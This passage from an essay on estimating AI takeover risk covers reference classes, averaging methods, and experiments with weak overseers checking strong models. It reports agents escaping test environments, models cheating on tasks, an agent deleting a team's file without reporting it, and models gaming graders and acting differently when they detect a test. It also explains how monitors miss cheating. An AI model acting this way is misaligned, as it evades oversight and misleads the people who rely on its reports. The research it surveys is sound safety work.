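| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
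| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Newly dominant species | Share of resources taken | Near 0% | 50% | 6.0% | 0.01% |
| States and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Earlier major inventions | Chance of transforming the world | 1.3% | 17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
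| AI systems up to 2023 | Forecast share of the economy | 34.3% | 69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |

The ranges are wide because each class mixes very different measures. For products, the highest figure is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, and the lowest is the chance of dying from recalled meat. As Freitas-Groff notes, recalls become more common when a society cares more about safety, so a high rate may be a good sign.

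The 50% for states and companies started as 99.9%, the share of people who are citizens of some country. He halved it because he gave even odds to two views of how fast AI would move. It could repeat the whole growth of human institutions within fifty years if it moves at the pace of its computations, but he assumes it gets almost nowhere in that time at the ordinary pace. However, being a citizen is very different from having one's resources under state control, and the government assets in the same class are only 9.4% of the world total before halving.

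The rows for AI systems are now mostly of historical interest. For deaths, he used a database of AI incidents, fewer than ten of which had killed anyone on the most reasonable count. He fitted several standard curves to those deaths and extended them to 8 billion deaths, but none passed a test of fit. The record also ends before AI agents escaped their test environments, as some had by August 2026. He took the economic forecasts from a 2017 McKinsey report on automation and partly adjusted them with a 2023 Goldman Sachs report.

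He combined the classes using weights based partly on intuition. Counts that nearly duplicate each other share their weight. Newly dominant species get the most weight, known extinction threats come next, and the others get far less. He invites readers to change the weights.

### One extinction, three rates

About half of the world's megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans reached them. What rate does that give for the reference class "a newly intelligent species arrives"?

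If humans are the only member of the class, the rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for great apes is 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. For the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. The same fossils give rates that differ by a factor of about 450 depending on how the class is defined, which is the reference class problem again.

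He also considered other human species, which competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and land. Of about 18 species in the genus, he thought one, the Neanderthals, might have died out because of us. That would be 5% to 6%, but he left it out because the evidence was too unclear.

Most of the other entries for this class, including the shrinking of wildlife populations and the spread of farmland, also come from the rise of humans, so they aren't independent cases. The islands to which people brought foreign mammals provide more independent ones. Each new mammal predator on these islands raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no measurable effect. But rats and cats are not much cleverer than the animals they replaced, so these cases are better evidence about the effects of sudden arrivals than about the effects of intelligence.

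### A record with no extinctions in it

People have invented many things that might have seemed able to end the human race, and none of them has. Dividing zero by the number of inventions gives a rate of zero, which is clearly too confident. Freitas-Groff therefore started from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way of representing near-ignorance about a rate. In practice it adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record. With *k* extinctions among *n* inventions, the estimate is

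(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

With none, this becomes 0.5 / (*n* + 1). His lowest figure corresponds to 81 inventions: 0.5 / 82 is 0.61%.

The result depends heavily on how one counts. When he grouped the inventions into distinct categories, there were only nine, which gives 0.5 / 10, or 5%. The starting distribution matters too. For all 81 inventions, Laplace's rule, which adds one case of each kind, gives 1 / 83, or 1.2%, twice the 0.6% that comes from 0.5 / 82.

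He also worked out how large the risk could be without making the record very surprising. If each invention had a chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all 81 would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which falls to 1% when *p* is about 5.5%. With nine categories instead of 81 inventions, *p* could be as high as 40% before the chance of survival fell to 1%. So the history of technology rules out very little if only nine of its entries are separate.

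Nobody could have recorded a human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it. The absence of past extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an absence of past car crashes would be. Freitas-Groff still suspects that the range of 0.61% to 6.3% is too high, because the calculation leaves out everything else people know, including how hard it is to kill every human.

### Two ways to average

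If one reference class gives a 50% chance of takeover, another gives 0.5%, and both deserve equal weight, the arithmetic mean is about 25%.

The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 0.5% is odds of about 0.00503. The square root of their product is 0.0709, which converts back to a probability of 0.0709 / 1.0709, or about 6.6%.

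The difference between 25% and 6.6% comes entirely from the averaging method, and it grows as the lower class's figure shrinks. If the second class gave 0.005% instead, the arithmetic mean would still be 25%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.7%. Freitas-Groff's classes differ by many orders of magnitude, so his overall average for extinction within fifty years is 3.75% with the arithmetic mean but only 0.03% with the geometric mean. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so he replaced each zero with the next lowest figure, which gives that figure a lot of influence.

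One advantage of the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether the classes are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't, which doubles the odds. The geometric estimate rises from 6.6% to 12.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 40%, while updating both classes first gives 34%.

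But the arithmetic mean fits some situations better. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts is right, and both are equally likely to be the one, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean.

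Reference classes look more like this second situation. They are rival descriptions of what AI is, and a very low rate among asteroids doesn't make AI any safer if AI is more like a new species. That favours the arithmetic mean, but the classes with the highest rates then dominate the result. Anyone who gives a weight of one tenth to a class with a rate of 50% can't end up below 5%, however low the other rates are. The dispute is then about how much weight that class deserves, which can't be settled by counting.

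### Errors in the takeover figures

In the last row of the table, the arithmetic mean of 30.5% is lower than the stated minimum of 34.3%, which is impossible. The minimum also doesn't match any of the seven forecasts the row is based on, which range from 52% to 69%. Freitas-Groff doesn't explain either number.

The likely reason is a mistake in the weights. The first two forecasts are 69.3% and 52.8%. Giving each a weight of a quarter, and the other five no weight, produces both the 30.5% and his geometric mean of 55.8%. But those weights add up to a half instead of one. With weights of a half each, the two forecasts average 61%, which would raise his overall arithmetic mean for takeover by about three percentage points for every tenth of the total weight that the class carries.

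A second slip probably affects the headline result. His two overall averages for takeover are 15.7% and 25.8%, and the second, a geometric mean, is probably too high. By the same method he gets only 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for the eventual share. Combining the four geometric means in the table with equal weights gives about 5%, and extra weight on species, the class with by far the lowest figure, would lower it further. The choice of average therefore seems to matter a great deal for takeover too, even though the closeness of his two averages makes the result look robust.

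These mistakes make the 16% to 26% range a poor number to quote, but they don't discredit the exercise. People can find them only because he showed his working.

### Extinction, resources and control

Freitas-Groff counted extinctions and shares of resources, neither of which measures loss of control. Chimpanzees lost control of their future without going extinct, so their case would count as a success in an extinction rate. The resource share can instead overstate the loss of control. A company might let AI systems run half its business and still be able to stop them, but the forecasts would count that half as belonging to AI. Freitas-Groff recognises this. He defines takeover so broadly that it could leave people better off, and he has said that his range of 5% to 60% doesn't exclude human autonomy. He roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future, a sort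 of midpoint between his results for extinction and for influence.

He also averages shares together with probabilities. The rows for species and states give the share of the world that a party controls, while the row for major inventions gives the chance that one transforms everything. A certainty that AI will control 20% of resources and a 20% chance that it will control all of them would both be entered as 20%. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stay in charge, because people who keep 80% of the resources can probably still set limits.

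To count how often control works, we would need cases in which a weaker party tried to set limits on a stronger one, and a record of whether the limits held. Institutions probably have thousands of such cases, but none of his classes records them.

### Other counts

No later work seems to have estimated a base rate for AI takeover from a comparable set of reference classes. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists precedents for thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong. Its author chose cases in which a similar pattern had caused serious harm, so these cases don't provide a base rate.

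Jacob Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* counts disasters of every kind. Since 1500, eleven events, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. He found that the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the death toll, so an event that kills 10% should have about a 0.2% chance of occurring each year, or 5% over 25 years.

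Extending his line to the death of everyone, which he doesn't do, would give 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years. But the line may not extend that far. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* finds that in conflicts, deadlier years become rare very abruptly once the toll passes about 0.1% of humanity. Curves fitted to that end of the record give an "astronomically low" annual chance of extinction. The two data sets differ, but as with the two averages, the answer depends largely on the choice of method.

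*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that estimates from past cases can't guide governments, because AI has no reference class, whereas a driver can be compared with other drivers. Freitas-Groff's work suggests that AI has too many reference classes rather than none, which leaves a government that needs a single number in much the same position.

Some recent policy research uses judgement instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models international agreements to slow AI. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, with 25% as a lower alternative, and 40% if regulators cap the risk each company may take. It presents these figures as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates. All three are well above Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction, though "catastrophe" could also include outcomes that people survive.

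### Where the mammoths died

The differences within a reference class may be more useful than its average. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the megafauna died out, according to Freitas-Groff. In Africa and Eurasia, 11% to 26% did. Humans were equally intelligent everywhere, so the gap in intelligence between humans and animals can't explain the difference.

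Steinhardt gives the usual explanation that African and Eurasian mammals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors for hundreds of thousands of years, so they had time to develop defences. Climate change also killed many species, especially in Eurasia, so comparing the regions doesn't isolate the effect of humans. But if the explanation is right, how suddenly the stronger party arrived mattered a great deal, and AI is arriving far faster than humans did anywhere. People can also invent defences on purpose, which is much faster than evolving them but still takes time.

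## Experiments with weak overseers and strong models

People won't have hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to AI, as the mammals of Africa and Eurasia had to adapt to humans, but they can practise overseeing it. Researchers already ask weaker AI models, or people with no expertise in a subject, to check the work of stronger models, and count how often the checks succeed.

These experiments are the closest reference class to the question. The stronger party is an AI system, the weaker party tries to oversee it, and the researchers record failures as well as successes. They can also widen the capability gap and repeat the test, which nobody can do with humans and chimpanzees. If success falls along a regular curve as the gap widens, a forecaster can extend the curve instead of arguing over whether AI is more like a new species or a surgeon. The forecast might still be wrong, because the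 trend might not continue, but tests on the next generation of models would reveal the error.

### Creating and scoring a gap

Researchers usually create a capability gap by having a small or old model oversee a larger or newer one. When the overseers are human, researchers pick subjects that few people know about. Some experiments instead hide information from the overseer, such as a story that only the stronger models can read. This is convenient, but the overseer then lacks information rather than ability, and a stronger model can help just by quoting the story.

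Researchers can measure the capability gap between an overseer and a model by giving both the same problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles, with Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%. Researchers can also rate many models on one scale from contests between them, as chess federations rate players. Both scores measure how well a model does tasks, which may be quite different from how well it checks another model's work.

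### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn from a weak one's answers without simply copying its mistakes. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the result, a model at the level of GPT-4 that learned only from one at the level of GPT-2 made up a substantial part of the difference between them. Researchers score such experiments by the *performance gap recovered*:

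(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could get 90% right with perfect training, a student that gets 81% right has recovered 70% of the gap.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the effect to the student's earlier training. The student probably has most of the skill already, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. They also find that the teacher's bias limits how far the student can improve. A maths teacher who marks one sum in ten wrong at random does little lasting harm because the mistakes follow no pattern, but one who always forgets to carry will pass that mistake on to the class.

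In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much better result from nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days at a cost of about $18,000. Two of its researchers had earlier spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 0.23, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion. But the copies also cheated in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The 0.97 is therefore evidence about one small test with an answer key, and weak evidence about how much of a superhuman model's ability people could draw out.

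The student in these experiments also has no reason to resist its teacher. The experiments test whether weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities, but an overseer also has to notice and reject bad work.

### Judging a debate

Bowkis's idea of having AI systems debate in front of a judge goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did slightly better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when the judge could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

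Results from 2026 depend heavily on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy. When small groups of judges pooled their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

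The 507 judges were split across five experiments, so each figure comes from about 100 people. With a sample that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence that debate improved on the judges' starting point is stronger.

Weaker AI judges gained less. In one setting, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. The results with human judges don't carry over to plans that hand the judging to AI.

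Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. One copy of the stronger model proposes an answer, a second copy agrees or disagrees with it, and the weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The table shows how many more points the judge scored with debate than with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Stronger model | Problems solved | Judge | Problems solved | Gain from debate |
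| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problems solved, but debate helped one of them ten times as much as the other. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairs can't establish a law.

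Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the stronger models work through their differences together instead of trying to win. It reports that this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did about 3% worse for the stronger ones.

### How success changes as the gap grows

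None of these studies draws the curve a forecaster would want. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to, by treating oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They ran many models against each other in four games:

| Game | What the other side does | How the overseer wins | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
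| Mafia | One player secretly eliminates the others | Five villagers work out who it is and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers | The judge picks the right one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful flaw in a program that still passes its tests | An inspector flags the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays a company's AI that wants to escape | A monitor contains it for five simulated months | 9.4% |

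The points come from the Elo system, which chess players use. If the other side's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A deficit of 200 points gives 24%, 400 gives 9% and 800 gives 1%.

Each model has a general rating and, for each game, separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The gap in the table is the difference in general rating, so the outcome of each game depends on how much extra general ability helps each side.

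Greater intelligence sometimes stops helping. Engels and colleagues first tested a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a model that has found this strategy gains nothing from being more intelligent. If some real oversight tasks are like this, an overseer needs only enough capability to do the task well, even if the system it oversees is more capable.

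The four oversight games didn't reach that point, and they differed in which side improved more as models became more capable. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the side hiding the flaw improved faster, mostly because more capable models produced more flaws that worked. Those flaws were no harder to detect.

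The overseer's estimated success generally falls as the capability gap grows. In Debate it falls only towards 50%, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so the 51.7% is much less impressive than it looks beside the other figures. The curves give some quantitative support to Hinton's view that a larger gap makes control harder. But the models were playing roles, many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and a language model decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped.

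### Overseeing in steps

The success rates in the table also assume that the overseer can work through intermediaries. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues give a formula for when this helps. Suppose the target's rating in a game is 300 points above the first overseer's, so direct oversight works 15% of the time, and suppose both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability. The formula then gives these chances of success:

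| Overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| 700 points | 15% | 58% | 71% | 76% |

A chain of AI overseers is therefore a good idea only if the task favours the overseer. If it doesn't, each extra step adds another chance to fail. The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true if the models share blind spots.

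Oversight would also have to keep working as new systems arrived. If each generation brought a 1% chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control would fall to about 50% after 69 generations.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that capability is what overseers usually lack. It tested nine language models as monitors on a task with a leak they could detect. In the easiest version, the leak was a mismatch of types that a 20-line program could spot every time. The models averaged 60.9%, close to guessing, and the more capable ones did not do detectably better. When told what to compare, the same models reached 99.7% and 100%. On the main task, 16.2 points of the shortfall remained unexplained even when the models were given the procedure.

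Nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect of capability. But the result is a reason not to treat every failure of oversight as proof that the overseer was too weak. Some of these monitors failed because they lacked information about what to look for, and better instructions could supply much of it.

### Cheating under ordinary supervision

In oversight games, researchers instruct one side to misbehave. They can also give models ordinary jobs and see how often the models cheat. *Reward hacking* means passing a task's check without doing what the task was for. In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions the incident while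 reporting on newer tests by the security startup Gray Swan.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates for eight of the models were:

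| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so "current AI" is a poor reference class. The eight rates average 18.8%, which is close to Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate but not to the other seven. Rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Citing Gemini 3.8 Flash to argue that AI systems cheat, or Astra to argue that developers have nearly solved the problem, would be choosing a case for its outcome.

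Under Reichenbach's rule, the reference class is one version of one model. That works for a company choosing a model for next month, but a forecast about much more capable systems needs evidence that carries over from one version to the next. The spread in cheating rates across models may be more useful for such a forecast. The models with the seven lowest rates came from OpenAI and Anthropic and included both companies' flagships, so high capability doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. How developers train their models probably makes a large difference.

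A single cheating rate per model is also too simple, because the rate depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of each other's submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

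An overseer who catches an agent cheating also has to keep other agents from seeing the cheating. A test of agents working alone would miss this, because an agent that is honest alone may cheat when the agents around it do.

### When good behaviour is weak evidence

Evaluators can count only the cheating they detect, and detecting it is itself a case of weaker overseers checking a stronger model. UK AISI, the British institute whose evaluation Christiano described, uses an AI monitor to read what agents did and calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a monitor's judgement. This method can catch only cheats that use the loopholes the designers thought to plant.

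Measured cheating could fall while real cheating rises. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and its monitor catches 80% of them, for a measured rate of 8%. If its successor cheats in 20% of runs but the monitor catches only 30% of them, the measured rate drops to 6%. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that more capable models may find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

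A model may also behave well to get a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that pursues what its developers want and a model that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the *grader*, the automated process that scores answers, rewards what the developers want. To tell these motives apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

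Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. With a version saved late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so training widened the difference from 16 to 78 percentage points.

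These models were not finished products, and the trend varied between tests, but the result shows that ordinary training for capability can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences than to its developers' wishes. A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

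### Small gaps and known answers

Nearly all these experiments use gaps much smaller than the one in Hinton's argument. At a gap of 400 Elo points, people would prefer the weaker model's answer about once in eleven comparisons. No comparable figure exists for the gap between humans and a system that outdoes them at nearly everything. Extrapolating the curves that far would be as risky as extrapolating from Steinhardt's record of disasters to human extinction.

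Researchers also have to know the right answer to score the overseer, so they choose logic puzzles, programs with tests, and established facts. The experiments therefore leave out the most worrying tasks, those for which nobody has an answer key.

The stronger models usually don't try very hard to mislead the overseer either. They argue for a wrong answer or hide a flaw because a prompt tells them to, and they have had no practice at beating that particular overseer. Training can give them that practice. In one experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, models trained by debating before a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite a more hopeful result from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which models trained through debate cheated less than models trained only on another AI's ratings.

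Little is known about how these oversight methods work in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says no one has documented a leading AI company using them in production.

### A proof too long to read

One recent case had no answer key, and the check didn't depend on the stronger party's honesty. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Yet a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

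They could do so because the proof was written in Lean, a language for *formal proofs*. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines these as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A fairly small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in under four. He ran the checks with an AI coding agent, but he also published the files and instructions so that others can repeat the checks without relying on the agent's report.

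People still had to confirm that the proof was about the right statement. This check was short because experts had already vetted a definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how the check can go wrong. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code, and the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

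Proof checkers can be wrong too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He built a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. The communities used it alongside several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, which makes a shared mistake much less likely.

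As with the Airlock, a simple program could check work it could never have produced. The gap in ability was very wide here, because the kernel cannot generate mathematical ideas.

### Why conduct is harder to check

A proof contains everything needed to check it, and the standard it has to meet is fixed in advance. But an agent's conduct has consequences that the record of its actions doesn't show. Whether an email was honest depends on what the sender knew, and whether it did harm may depend on what the recipient does a week later.

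A finished proof also can't react to the person checking it. The communities ran their checkers on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. An agent that is still running may notice the overseer and change its behaviour, as some of Højmark and colleagues' models did. Mathematicians lose nothing by rejecting a faulty proof, but an overseer may find a faulty action too late to undo it.

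A proof's validity doesn't depend on the honesty of the system that produced it, but a dishonest agent's good work one week is poor evidence of how it will act the next. Proof-carrying contracts can extend some of the advantages of proof to an agent's conduct, but precise rules can leave out a lot, as Gray Swan's storage test shows. The agent in that test freed up space as instructed, and a checker could recognize the problem only by knowing that another team still needed the file.

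## How a dispute over reference classes could be settled

There is no equivalent of a proof checker for deciding whether AI is more like a new species or a clever employee. People who disagree about this often repeat their favourite comparison. Yudkowsky called the habit "reference class tennis" in a 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows drivers a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that everyone has a different favourite. Robin Hanson compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate. Neither gives the other a reason to switch, so the argument usually ends when one side quits without changing its mind.

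Yudkowsky gave three signs of the game. First, people can choose from many reference classes, and each person has a favourite. Second, the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Third, the speaker uses the class to end the discussion, as if things in that class always turned out the same way. He contrasted this with his conversations with Nick Bostrom, who was more hopeful than he was about AI that only answers questions. The two would discuss how a particular plan would work.

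One reader pointed out that refusing to compare cases is also a way to win the argument. Someone who insists on discussing only the details has already decided that the record of similar cases doesn't matter, and that can lead to terrible predictions too. This seems right, and it means that how people use a comparison matters more than whether they use one. A comparison can advance the discussion if its supporter can say what result would count against it.

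### Rough classes and loose words

Some people defend even rough reference classes because they think unaided judgement is worse. Yudkowsky's opponent in the earlier argument about the outside view supported this with examples from politics and economics. Commentators say after a landslide election that the winning party will rule for good, but in other decades its rivals have always come back. People also tend to think each recession is the worst ever, though most are not. One reader suspected that these examples were cherry-picked, and another doubted that many people had really expected the British Conservatives never to govern again after their defeat in 1997.

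Better evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume no change, and extend the current trend. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and AI has not changed slowly.

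Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts that reference classes are useful but proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view". The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The studies that made the outside view respectable had tested something much narrower, so the other methods had a reputation those studies didn't support. He wanted people to say "trend", "analogy" or "wild guess" instead.

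Yudkowsky worried that people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting". Another reader had rarely encountered the confusion and thought most intellectuals pay too little attention to past cases anyway. This reader preferred saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that there is more than one.

Kokotajlo's advice is useful here because the chimpanzee argument is an analogy, and calling it an outside view suggests that someone has counted past cases. But precise words don't remove the need for judgement. Even someone predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping has to decide whether to count only the last ten years or their whole adult life.

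### Eight weeks of argument

The best test of whether argument can settle such a dispute took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

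The participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the 22 people is on record as having changed a forecast because of evidence about a reference class, citing a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

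Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because both groups could summarise each other's best arguments well. The result isn't unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

The forecasts were about human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which is a much narrower outcome than losing control. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as large an advantage over humans as humans had over other animals in 2023. This is nearly the same as the chimpanzee comparison. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both medians imply that it will happen, though some participants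 might not have minded. The groups were also closer on the chance of bad outcomes of several kinds over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

### The questions that would have moved them

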